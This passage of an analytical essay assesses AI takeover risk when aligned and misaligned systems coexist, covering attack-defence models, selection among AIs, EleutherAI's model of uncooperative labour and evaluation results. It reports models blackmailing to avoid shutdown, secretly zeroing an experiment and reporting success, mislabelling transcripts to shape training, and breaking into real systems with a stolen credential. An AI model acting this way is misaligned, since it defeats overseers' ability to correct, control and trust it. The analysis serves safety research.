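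Suppose D's system gains influence only through trade and persuasion, and D believes the system is safe. A's system has no right to enter D's servers, and the police have no crime to investigate. D could give the others access if it came to accept that its system was misaligned, so defence depends partly on having evidence that would convince D.

Obeying the law also has advantages. Otto and SammyDMartin note that defenders may have money, staff, public credibility and help from the authorities. D's escaped copies couldn't openly rent a data centre or take a supplier to court, and anyone they hired might talk. These advantages matter less if a takeover needs only a few resources that are easy to steal.

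*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, proposes making lawful behaviour more attractive to AI agents by letting them hold property through legal entities called A-corps, whose assets the authorities could monitor and confiscate. Agents that profited from this arrangement would have less reason to go rogue and some reason to stop others from doing so. But a patient misaligned agent could also begin a slow takeover by building up wealth legally until it no longer needed the arrangement.

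The legal disadvantage is probably most serious in a slow takeover. Governments could grant emergency powers during an open attack, though perhaps not quickly enough. They would find it much harder to justify shutting down a profitable system that had broken no law.

### A win in one domain may be enough

Otto and SammyDMartin call their central claim the "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is sufficient for a takeover, good defences elsewhere don't help. This is true by definition, because "sufficient" means that the other defences can't prevent the takeover. People can still disagree about whether such a domain exists and whether the attacker would win in it.

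Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, gives a reason to expect attackers to have an advantage. An attacker can choose any form of attack, but a defender has to respond to whichever one the attacker picks. He thinks the most dangerous forms would be cheap or easy to hide, and would favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, but they require scarce uranium and complicated development, which has helped limit the number of nuclear powers to about nine. A cheap weapon of similar power would be much harder to ban. Tyre also expects each new generation of AI to discover new technologies, so a balance that favours defence might last only months.

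Suppose there are five routes to a takeover, and the defence on each has a 95% chance of holding. If the defences are independent, all five hold with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. To raise that probability to 95%, each would have to hold about 99% of the time. The 77% figure assumes that the attacker can try all five routes or find one whose defence will fail. An attacker that had to pick one route blindly would fail 95% of the time.

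Correlation between the five defences would help the defenders, because all five are necessary. If they always held or failed together, the chance that all five hold would be 95%. Correlation hurts when defences back one another up on the same route, as with the spare pump that fails along with the first. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this point about layers of AI safety techniques, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes it about AI monitors in finance, which share a blind spot if they share a foundation model. Using copies of one excellent aligned system everywhere could therefore make it more likely that all five routes are safe, but make the backups on each route almost worthless.

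Some historical evidence counts against the single-domain argument. A reader pointed out to Tyre that Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine but still failed to defeat it quickly. German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost the war. Tyre is unsure how to answer, but suggests that attackers usually want to conquer rather than annihilate, and that people may mostly remember wars in which neither side had an overwhelming advantage.

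Biology is the most plausible decisive domain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. But a disease that killed most people wouldn't necessarily put an AI in power. If the AI still needed human workers to run power stations and make chips, it could destroy itself along with its opponents. Biological weapons would be enough for a takeover only if machines could do that work, or if the threat alone made people surrender.

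Someone who accepts the single-domain argument should use the concave risk curve, because a second or third misaligned system would only provide more ways to exploit the same weakness. On that curve, correlated alignment failures lower the total risk.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers may also get many chances, and defenders have to stop every attempt. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 succeeds is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

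But real attempts wouldn't be independent, because both sides learn from failures. The table shows what happens if each failure changes the next attempt's chance of success by a twentieth of its current value.

| Effect of each failure | Chance that at least one of 30 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|
| The attacker's next chance rises by a twentieth | 74% |
| Nothing changes | 45% |
| The attacker's next chance falls by a twentieth | 27% |

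In the top row, the chance per attempt grows from 2% to about 8% by the thirtieth attempt. In the bottom row, the total chance never exceeds about 33%, even with unlimited attempts. A small difference in who learns faster therefore matters more than the exact starting probability.

Getting caught could matter even more. If each failed attempt had a 20% chance of leading people to find and permanently shut down the attacker, its chance of ever succeeding would be about 9%. This is a strong argument for the defenders, provided shutting down one system also removes its hidden copies and its developer doesn't release a successor with the same flaw.

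Attempts can be correlated even if nobody learns anything. The 2% might be an average of an 80% chance that the defences are perfect and a 20% chance that each attempt succeeds 10% of the time. The risk over 30 attempts is then 19%, because in most cases every attempt fails. Each failure is also evidence that the defences are sound, but anyone who compounds an average success rate over many attempts assumes that it isn't.

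### People have to trust defenders before giving them power

To stop a capable attacker, an aligned system needs access to networks, laboratories and perhaps weapons. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, thinks using superhuman help against a superhuman enemy makes sense, but warns that nobody knows how to build a helper that is guaranteed to be safe. In the four-developer world, if people can't tell which system is misaligned and put one in charge of defence at random, they have a 25% chance of choosing D's. The more access they give it, the worse that mistake would be. Spending a year checking the systems first would give the attacker that time to prepare.

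*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that apparent success at alignment could make governments and companies complacent. It adds that even a well-aligned system might not stay aligned, especially if it had to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

Bengio proposes dividing the power among several independent non-profit laboratories. A group of democracies would fund them, and they would share their progress with one another. If one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, that AI would face several good AIs at least as capable. This would reduce the damage from trusting the wrong system, but the sharing could give every laboratory's AI the same hidden flaw. The laboratories would therefore need to share enough to stay equally capable but use different alignment methods.

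Bengio also wants the laboratories to keep their defensive methods secret so that attackers can't design around them. This is the opposite of LeCun's advice to publish. Secrecy may give the defenders an advantage, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check that the defenders deserve their power.

### Careful developers may be slower

Safety tests take time, so a developer that skips them can deploy a newer system. Suppose AI capability doubles every four months, and developer A tests each system for three months while developer D doesn't test at all. If their research is equally advanced, D's deployed system will be about 1.7 times as capable as A's. A would need a three-month research lead to match D's deployed system.

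Bengio expects organisations that build dangerous AI in secret to have less money and fewer top scientists, so careful developers might well have such a lead. That is a good reply if the misaligned system comes from a criminal group or a small clandestine project, but it is less reassuring if the system comes from D, a major company that competes openly and doesn't know its system is misaligned.

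Careful people may also be slower to use force. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, imagines a world in which alignment works and many people own obedient AIs that can improve themselves. He thinks the first owner to tell an AI to hide, build up its strength and attack would probably win. A commenter objected that a responsible group could then act first and secure the world. Herd agreed that this would require the same capabilities, but he still expected the worst actor to move first, because better people would be more reluctant to risk mass destruction. His scenario involves people misusing aligned AIs, but a misaligned AI wouldn't be reluctant to attack either.

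### A guarantee of safety would require near-total power

If a responsible group did move first, it would be attempting what Soares calls a pivotal action. Tyre quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose example is destroying all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Herd thinks early systems would have to hack rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones, which could fail or start a nuclear war. Otto and SammyDMartin suggest that an AI acting even slightly outside the law might provoke such a backlash that it would have to take over the world to continue.

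To guarantee that it stops every misaligned system, a defender must be able to find hidden projects in every country and shut them down whether or not the governments there agree. A system that can do this can also rule those countries, so people's safety would depend entirely on its goals and on whoever controls it.

If defence by several systems holds 77% of the time, relying instead on a single all-powerful defender with a 10% chance of being misaligned would reduce takeover risk from 23% to 10%. But if the 10% turned out to be too low, people couldn't correct the mistake. The figure also leaves out the risk that the defender's owners use it to set up a dictatorship, because that wouldn't count as an AI takeover. Bengio regards control of superhuman AI by a few people as a major threat to democracy.

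Less drastic measures could achieve the same reduction. Raising the reliability of each of the five defences from 95% to 98% would give a 90% chance that all five hold, without putting any one system in charge. The argument about near-total power is convincing against anyone who promises certainty, but it doesn't rule out ordinary defences making takeover unlikely.

### Nielsen's argument about dangerous technology

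Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks the debate about rogue AI misses a more basic danger. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but few people before the twentieth century could have guessed that bringing together two pieces of metal, each small enough to carry, could destroy a city.

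Nielsen expects superintelligent AI to speed up science so much that people find such recipes sooner, if they exist. He doesn't think alignment would keep them secret. In a later talk on why experts disagree about the risk, he argues that the knowledge behind useful technologies is often close to the knowledge behind weapons, and that people will disagree about where to draw the line. Safeguards are also easy to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make an open model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain pandemic viruses. Perfectly obedient AIs could therefore give millions of people access to terrible weapons.

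Nielsen thinks the best reply is that people have usually managed new dangers as they arose. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, control laboratory equipment and use AI to help. Whether something is a recipe for ruin also depends on what people build first. For example, a new virus is much less dangerous to a population that already has some immunity. He accepts that this approach will work well for a while, but doubts that institutions can adapt if capabilities grow very quickly. He also thinks some recipes might be impossible to defend against, in which case the only protection would be to prevent their discovery.

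When every system is aligned, the danger from a recipe for ruin is misuse, which doesn't add to takeover risk. Misaligned systems in a mixed world would also have access to the recipe. This makes the single-domain argument more plausible, although taking control requires more than the ability to destroy.

Nielsen also concludes that alignment research may be counterproductive, because it makes powerful AI easier to sell and so speeds up its development. A reader of his talk replied that people could align AIs to a principle of not developing technologies that human institutions can't handle. Scientists foresaw the dangers of nuclear chain reactions and of mirror bacteria (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not recognise) before anyone had created either, and a superintelligent AI should be better still at foreseeing such dangers. The principle could work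 if every capable system followed it. In the four-developer world, A, B and C's systems might refuse to develop a dangerous technology while D's went ahead, and the three would then have to defend people against something they had avoided studying.

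## The view that the mix shifts over time

The mix of aligned and misaligned systems can change as developers replace their models every few months, customers switch between them, and AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI. If those processes favour misaligned systems, a mix that is safe in its first year may not be safe in its fifth. Arguments about whether aligned systems could hold off misaligned ones usually leave this out by starting from a fixed mix, such as three aligned systems and one misaligned.

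### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will shift the mix of aligned and misaligned systems over time. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as individuals vary, each generation resembles the one before, and some variants spread faster than others. He thinks AI will meet all three conditions because companies build different systems, base new versions on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

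In one of Hendrycks's examples, most companies tell their AIs not to break the law, but a less responsible one tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, and though it may rarely use them, it does better whenever breaking the law would help, so other companies have a reason to copy it. An AI that is hard to switch off also tends to outlast one that isn't. Hendrycks concludes that it isn't enough for some developers to build altruistic AIs, because others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

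The speed of this shift depends on the size of the advantage, which Hendrycks doesn't estimate. Suppose misaligned systems start out doing 5% of the world's AI work, and the ratio of their work to that of aligned systems grows by 10% with each generation of models. They would reach half after 31 generations, or more than 15 years at two generations a year. If the ratio grew by 50% each time, they would need between seven and eight generations, or less than four years. Hendrycks expects generations to become much shorter once AIs design their own successors.

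His word "selfish" also covers much more than misalignment. It applies even to an AI that takes people's jobs without knowing that people exist. Selection for that kind of selfishness could weaken humanity's position without producing any system that seeks power.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich think the domestication of animals is a better comparison. Breeders decide which animals reproduce, and can favour docile ones. AI developers have even more control, since they can foresee some effects of a change, borrow a competitor's idea, or redesign a system from scratch. Fierce competition between companies needn't produce selfish AI if customers want obedience. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AIs very dangerous if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

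Hendrycks thinks developers' choices offer little protection, because competition forces them to choose whatever keeps them in business. Developers can also select only for what they observe. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software changed how the engine ran during a test. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) applies this idea to AI. In its simulation, a model's measured answers on alignment tests determine how much it contributes to the next generation, so a model can spread by appearing aligned. The comparison to domestication is therefore reassuring only if developers can tell a docile system from one that is acting docile until it has a chance to do otherwise.

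In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that this was a string of verbal arguments and asked for a formal model. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) provides one. In its model, an aligned instance of an AI spends some of its resources helping people, while a self-directed one spends everything on copying itself. Every AI shares the benefit of making humanity richer, so aligned instances can compete only if they get a reward that self-directed ones don't.

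Lo and Zhao find one in shared failures. Copies of an AI run on the same weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable many of them at once, and people may choose to restore the helpful ones. Here is a toy version with invented numbers. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves two copies and an aligned one leaves 1.5. In one generation out of ten, a shared failure strikes, after which a self-directed instance leaves 0.1 copies and an aligned one leaves 1, thanks to human help. Growth compounds, so the family of AIs that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. If a fraction *f* of its instances are aligned, that average is

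0.9 ln(2 − 0.5*f*) + 0.1 ln(0.1 + 0.9*f*)

This is highest when *f* is 0.3, so selection favours a family in which 30% of instances are aligned. If self-directed instances learn to repair themselves and leave 0.5 copies after a failure, the value of *f* that selection favours falls to zero.

In the full model too, selection favours no alignment at all if accuracy in choosing whom to restore falls below a certain level, or if AIs' ability to restore themselves rises above one. People may also stop judging which AIs deserve help, because judging takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Strict penalties can favour AIs that evade control, and alignment that people impose through restrictions can fade after the restrictions end. Even if some alignment survives, it may be too little to keep humanity alive.

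Lo and Zhao define alignment by what an AI does for people, so their 30% figure does not mean that 30% of systems would be aligned in the sense used here. Their result is still a reason not to extrapolate from the present, because AIs now depend on people, and selection is most likely to favour helpful AIs while they do.

### When one system ends up alone

The mix could also change suddenly if one system disabled all the others. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of how likely it is that a single strategic, power-seeking AGI will shape the future, rather than several, given that at least one exists.

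In their simplest model, the first AGI attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The first ends up alone if

attack time < lag time + defence time

where the lag is how long after the first AGI the second one begins its development. The time each AGI takes to become capable of attack or defence drops out, because both have to go through it. Suppose an attack takes 100 days to prepare, a defence takes 50, and the lag is 51. The attacker wins by a day. If both AGIs had fewer resources, so that each task took 50% longer, the attack would take 150 days and the defender would be ready after 126. Slowing everyone down can therefore preserve a mix, provided the lag doesn't grow too.

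If defence takes longer than attack, the first AGI wins however small its lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think this is likely, since cybersecurity seems to favour attackers when both sides have invested little. Having more AGIs helps the defenders, because an attacker has to beat all of them. An AGI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself first.

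They think several survivors would probably be safer for people than one. If each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, a lone survivor also has a 10% chance, whereas about 10% of a large population would be aligned and could act as humanity's advocates. Their judgement depends on whether a small aligned minority could protect people better than a 10% chance of a single aligned ruler. They accept that persistent war between AGIs could reverse it.

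Their AGIs all seek power, but an aligned system might refuse to attack because its overseers would object. In the four-developer world, D's system could end the mix if it took the lead, while A's would leave D free to try again. Suppose each developer is equally likely to lead in every generation of models, D's systems are always misaligned, and a misaligned leader always takes over. The chance that D's system has taken over is then 25% after one generation and 76% after five. These assumptions are pessimistic about A, B and C, who could use their time in the lead to strengthen everyone's defences. If they don't, the mix may last only until D leads.

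### EleutherAI's model of a changing mix

In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model of how the mix changes when AI does most of the work of building AI. The model divides that work into cooperative and uncooperative labour. Labour is uncooperative if a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag it and it tends to reproduce itself in later systems. For example, an AI might secretly alter its successor's training data to pass on its own aims. All other labour is cooperative.

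If *q* is the uncooperative share of AI labour, the share equation is

*q*′ = γ(*U*/*F* − *q*)

where *F* is all new production of AI labour and *U* is the uncooperative part of it. The share rises whenever new production is worse than the existing stock. The rate of change, *q*′, is per unit of growth in AI labour instead of per month, with one doubling equal to 0.69 units. Faster AI progress therefore brings the same outcome sooner but doesn't change it. The two production terms are

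*U* = (1 − *o*)*G*, with *G* = *k*(1 − *q*) + *k*ₕ*h* + *rq*

*F* = (1 − *q*) + *h* + *rq* − δ*oG*

Here *G* is uncooperative production before any repair. Its three parts are accidents by cooperative AI, accidents by people, and uncooperative AI reproducing itself.

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| *k* | Leakage: the fraction of cooperative AI's output that accidentally becomes uncooperative | 0.062 |
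| *k*ₕ | Leakage from human work | 0.062 |
| *h* | Human labour relative to AI labour | 5 at first, then falling towards 0 |
| *r* | How well uncooperative labour reproduces, relative to cooperative labour | 1 |
| *o* | Fixed fraction: the part of uncooperative production that monitoring catches and developers repair | 0.28 at first |
| δ | The part of the caught work that developers discard instead of making cooperative | 0.7 |
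| γ | How quickly new systems replace old ones, relative to growth | 1.75 |

On this view, the mix of aligned and misaligned systems changes over time. People and cooperative AI build better monitoring and repair known faults, while uncooperative AI works on evasion. AI also becomes harder to monitor as it grows more complex, even if no system is trying to hide. EleutherAI assumes that a unit of uncooperative labour contributes twice as much to evasion as a unit of cooperative labour contributes to monitoring, but has no strong reason for that ratio.

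The starting share comes from two sets of data. OpenAI used monitors to measure deception rates, which fell from about 4.8% for o3 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, and Google DeepMind found that Gemini models sabotaged 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks. EleutherAI took 2.5% as the observed rate and assumed that monitoring catches half the misbehaviour, which gives a true share of 5%. It then set leakage at the level that would keep this share steady under present conditions.

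On the central path, the share rises from 5% and settles near 25%, well above the 10% line that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. It rises mainly because human labour becomes less important. At first, people do five times as much work as AI, and self-reproduction accounts for about 12% of uncooperative production before repair. By the time the share settles, self-reproduction accounts for about 84%. The fraction repaired also falls, from 28% to about 19%. If it had stayed at 28%, the share would have settled near 16%.

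AI labour reaches parity with human labour after about a year. The uncooperative share crosses 10% when AI labour is about ten times human labour, roughly 1.4 years after parity, and passes 20% more than five years after parity. But when EleutherAI drew the uncertain parameters at random, most of the runs that ended above 20% crossed that level sooner. Half of them had crossed it by about 1.4 years after parity, and a quarter within five months of parity. About 35% of all runs ended below 10%.

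The central path would also stay below 10% if leakage were about half the estimate, if uncooperative AI reproduced less than 0.7 times as well as cooperative AI, if developers put about three times as much effort into monitoring, or if they fixed known problems about six times as fast. Faster fixing alone can't push the share much below 8%, because developers can't fix problems that haven't been found. Somewhat more leakage, or a better way for uncooperative AI to spread, would instead lead to it taking over the whole labour pool.

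The central path ends in the same place whatever the initial share. If that is right, an analyst who knew today's mix exactly could still infer little about the long run. The analyst would learn more from the rates at which new systems turn out misaligned and developers fix them.

### A version small enough to solve by hand

A reduced version makes the reason easier to see. Leave out human labour, let both kinds of AI reproduce equally well, and return all repaired work to the cooperative pool. Then *F* is 1, and the share stops changing when *q* = (1 − *o*)[*k* + (1 − *k*)*q*]. Solving for *q* gives

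*q* = (1 − *o*)*k* / [1 − (1 − *o*)(1 − *k*)]

The starting share doesn't appear in the formula. With leakage of 0.05 and a constant fixed fraction, these are the long-run results:

| Fixed fraction *o* | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 7% |

Without repair, even a low rate of turnover from cooperative to uncooperative would eventually make all AI labour uncooperative, though slowly. At EleutherAI's turnover rate, an uncooperative share that starts at 5% needs about 11 doublings of AI labour to reach half. With repair at a fixed fraction of 0.2, the share levels off at 17%, but it passes 10% after about two doublings.

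Christiano and Hendrycks in effect disagree about the value of *r*. EleutherAI sets it to 1, partly because of Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, under which cooperative AI can copy any good method of spreading. Hendrycks's argument implies a higher value. With *o* at 0.2, a 10% reproductive advantage for uncooperative AI raises its long-run share from 17% to 22%, and a 50% advantage raises it to 48%. A 10% disadvantage lowers it to 13%.

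### From uncooperative labour to takeover risk

EleutherAI designed the model for a world in which cooperative AI is far ahead, and warns against relying on it once the two pools are peers, which is when it matters most for estimating takeover risk. By then, uncooperative AI might attack its rivals instead of just hiding from monitors, and cooperative AI might not have the capacity to contain it. People might also notice the danger and move money from building AI to controlling it, but the model holds policy fixed. The 25% result is therefore better evidence that the mix could leave the safe range than that it would settle at 25%.

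The share of tasks on which systems misbehave is also different from the share of systems that are misaligned. EleutherAI measures cooperation task by task, so a 25% share could mean that D's system never cooperates and the other three always do, or that all four misbehave in a quarter of their tasks. People have three reliable defenders in the first case but may have none in the second. A patient misaligned system might add almost nothing to the measured share if it worked honestly on every task until it had a good chance to seize power.

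The model's most doubtful assumption is probably that all misbehaviour reproduces itself. An AI that cheats on a coding task today usually does nothing to make its successors cheat. If only a tenth of misbehaviour could reproduce itself, the long-run share would be about 1.5% instead of 25%. EleutherAI expects more of the misbehaviour to become self-reproducing over time but doesn't model the change. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, EleutherAI's plain-language guide to the model, calls the effect of that shift on leakage and reproduction the most important thing to understand.

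Leakage might also change over time. More capable AIs will probably get broader goals, such as increasing a company's market share, and these conflict with honesty and caution more often than narrow tasks do. In the reduced version with *o* at 0.2, doubling leakage to 0.1 raises the long-run share from 17% to 29%. A sudden jump would be much worse. EleutherAI set leakage at 0.9 to represent the misaligned AI in the AI 2027 scenario, and found that even 30-fold increases in both monitoring productivity and the speed of fixes would leave the share just above 10%. Smaller variations also add risk. When leakage and reproduction varied over time, the share ended below 10% in only 20% to 29% of runs, down from 35%, depending on the size and kind of variation.

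The model also treats the world's AI labour as one pool, which leaves out the competition between developers that Hendrycks worries about. Suppose, in the reduced version, that developers A, B and C each fix 40% of uncooperative production and settle at a 7% uncooperative share, while D fixes only 10% and settles at 31%. If all four start at the same size, the overall share is 13%. Now suppose D's AI labour doubles every four months because it spends less on repair, while the others' doubles every five. After two years, D does 43% of the work and the overall share is 17%. After five years, the overall share is 24%, although no developer's own systems have become worse. Customers or regulators could reverse this by avoiding D, if they could tell that its systems were worse.

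If the model is right, newer audits should find more misbehaviour in the same AI, and successive Anthropic reports show this for several AIs. This is only weak evidence for the model, since anyone who expects audits to improve would predict the same. But repeating audits on old AIs could be useful. If new methods eventually stopped finding more misbehaviour in an AI, developers could estimate its true rate of misbehaviour and how much the original audit had missed.

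Trends in observed misbehaviour could also provide a warning. In EleutherAI's random runs, 60% ended below the 10% line if observed misbehaviour at parity was no higher than it is today, compared with 29% if it was higher. The gap was wider when misbehaviour was measured at the point where AI labour reached five times human labour, at 79% and 22%. Still, for every good run there was a bad run whose observed misbehaviour never differed from it by more than two percentage points. A good record should therefore raise the weight on mostly aligned compositions in a takeover estimate, but only for the period it covers and perhaps the next few generations of models.

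## Do alignment failures occur at several developers at once?

EleutherAI treats AI labour as a single pool, which leaves open whether developer D could fail while A, B and C succeed. Suppose each developer has a 30% chance of producing a misaligned system. If failures are independent, A's system still has a 70% chance of being aligned after D's is found to be misaligned. If the correlation between them is ρ, A's chance of being misaligned rises to 0.3 + 0.7ρ. At a correlation of 0.5 that is 65%, which halves the chance that A's system can help against D's, to 35%. Correlation therefore tends to make aligned defenders less likely when people need them, though it doesn't always raise the total risk.

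### Shared causes and separate choices

Developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods. Nearly all use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards good results. If the grader has flaws, the model may learn to exploit them, which is called reward hacking. If two companies use similar practice tasks, their models could easily learn the same habit. A company may also train its model on a rival model's outputs (distillation), which could pass on flaws along with skills. Every developer also worries that a competitor will release first, so they may all cut corners at the same time.

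But developers also make different choices. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Google has published no specification of Gemini's behaviour comparable to Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. Safety effort varies too. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Those tasks test for misuse, so the result is only indirect evidence about misalignment.

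Different training may also produce different kinds of misbehaviour. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), OpenAI's GPT models tended to use indirect strategies in scenarios about loyalty and to break rules openly in scenarios about self-preservation. Some other model families had the opposite tendencies. The paper suggests differences in alignment training as a possible cause but doesn't test this.

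### Giving different models the same job

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces. Lynch and colleagues recall that frontier models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Some blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests with its newer models, so a failure that many developers share one year may affect only some of them the next, if some fix it sooner.

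OpenAI and Anthropic also ran safety tests on each other's public models that summer. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. On tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning enabled did worse. Each company had one model in each group, so the developer's name was a poor guide to how a particular model would behave. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that neither company's models seemed seriously misaligned. It also reports that o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse.

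The 2026 study by Lynch and colleagues covers models from six developers. In each run, one AI simulates a workplace around the model as an auditor, and a second AI classifies what the model did. Two of the scenarios used 20 runs per model.

In the first scenario, the model is a research agent on a fictional project to remove certain internal representations from an AI. The model has objected to the next experiment, and the project leader has overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the data for the training job with zeros. The job appeared to succeed but removed nothing, and Gemini reported it as a routine success until the leader asked direct questions. In the second scenario, the founder of a failing startup wants help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself.

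In a separate experiment, the models judged transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an order on ethical grounds, labeling each transcript as compliant or non-compliant. "Non-compliant" was plainly correct, but the prompt explained that developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to refuse such orders.

| Model | Secretly changed the experiment | Openly changed it without permission | Tampered with the founder's records | Gave the wrong label |
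|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0% | 25% | 5% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | 35% | 65% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 55% | 40% | 30% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | 0% | 40% | 100% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 5% | 50% | 85% | 14% |

A different model did worst on each measure. Models from every developer overrode the people in charge, and each of the 12 models in the research scenario did so in at least two of 20 runs. Almost all the cases of hiding it came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, also from Google, never hid it. The wrong labels came mostly from Claude models, five of which gave them 62% to 86% of the time. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that the correct label no longer threatened the refusals, Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels fell from 74% to 3%.

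The record tampering counts as misuse here because the founder supplied the aim. Excluding it, the two most worrying behaviours in the table, secret sabotage and dishonest labelling, each occur mainly in one developer's systems. This is moderately encouraging for the prospect of a mixed world.

But the design of the tests exaggerates these differences. Lynch and colleagues developed the research scenario largely against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and chose labelling transcripts that involve values Claude models tend to defend. They warn that other models might fail in a version of the scenario that nobody looked for. The joint evaluation had a similar problem, because some of OpenAI's prompts came from people who had searched for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. The samples are also small, so a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of about 16%.

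*AM-Bench* (2026), a broader test with similar results, ran ten frontier models through 35 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved 62% of the time on average, Gemini 3 Flash 55%, Grok 4.20 36% and DeepSeek-R1 33%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was close to zero. No two models had the same pattern of weaknesses. But misbehaviour nearly disappeared when a scenario contained neither a threat nor an opportunity, so one unusual situation could make several systems fail at once, as with the software versions discussed earlier.

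### Models that make the same mistakes

Studies of ordinary errors find much more similarity. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the variance formula given earlier, averaging three models with that correlation removes only about 15% of the error variance, while averaging three people with a correlation of 0.2 removes 53%.

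Some of the 0.77 correlation probably comes from surprising events rather than shared reasoning. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even if their reasons differ. The human range also comes from earlier research, which may have used easier or harder questions.

Multiple-choice tests avoid part of this problem, because models can choose different wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't always select the correct answer. People relying on several AIs to warn them about D's system could likewise get one correct warning and several confident denials.

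*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors more often when they come from the same developer, have the same base architecture, or are more accurate. If alignment failures follow the same pattern, they will become more correlated as systems approach the ability to take over, and estimates based on today's tests will overstate the chance that aligned and misaligned systems coexist. But the paper mainly measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, and estimating takeover risk requires knowing how often both are wrong in the first place.

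Alignment failures may also be less correlated across developers than factual errors are. Models probably share many factual errors because they learned from the same text. Whether a model hides its actions from its managers seems to depend more on later training, which differs between developers. The evidence suggests that alignment failures are partly correlated, so an analyst should try a wide range of values between independence and perfect correlation.

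### The break-ins during tests in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. In August, Meta announced that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta described this as similar to what other companies had reported. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Including the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents, incidents involving four developers came to light in one summer.

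Some of the shared cause lay outside the models. Anthropic's incidents all happened in tests built by its partner Irregular, a security firm. TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026) reports that Irregular was also running the evaluation in which Meta's model broke out. A faulty test environment can give several companies' models the same opportunity, but whether they take it depends on the models.

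Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three break-ins. It later found a fourth, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Comparing developers by their number of incidents would require knowing how many runs the others searched.

Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to operational mistakes than to misalignment. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used a stolen credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation.

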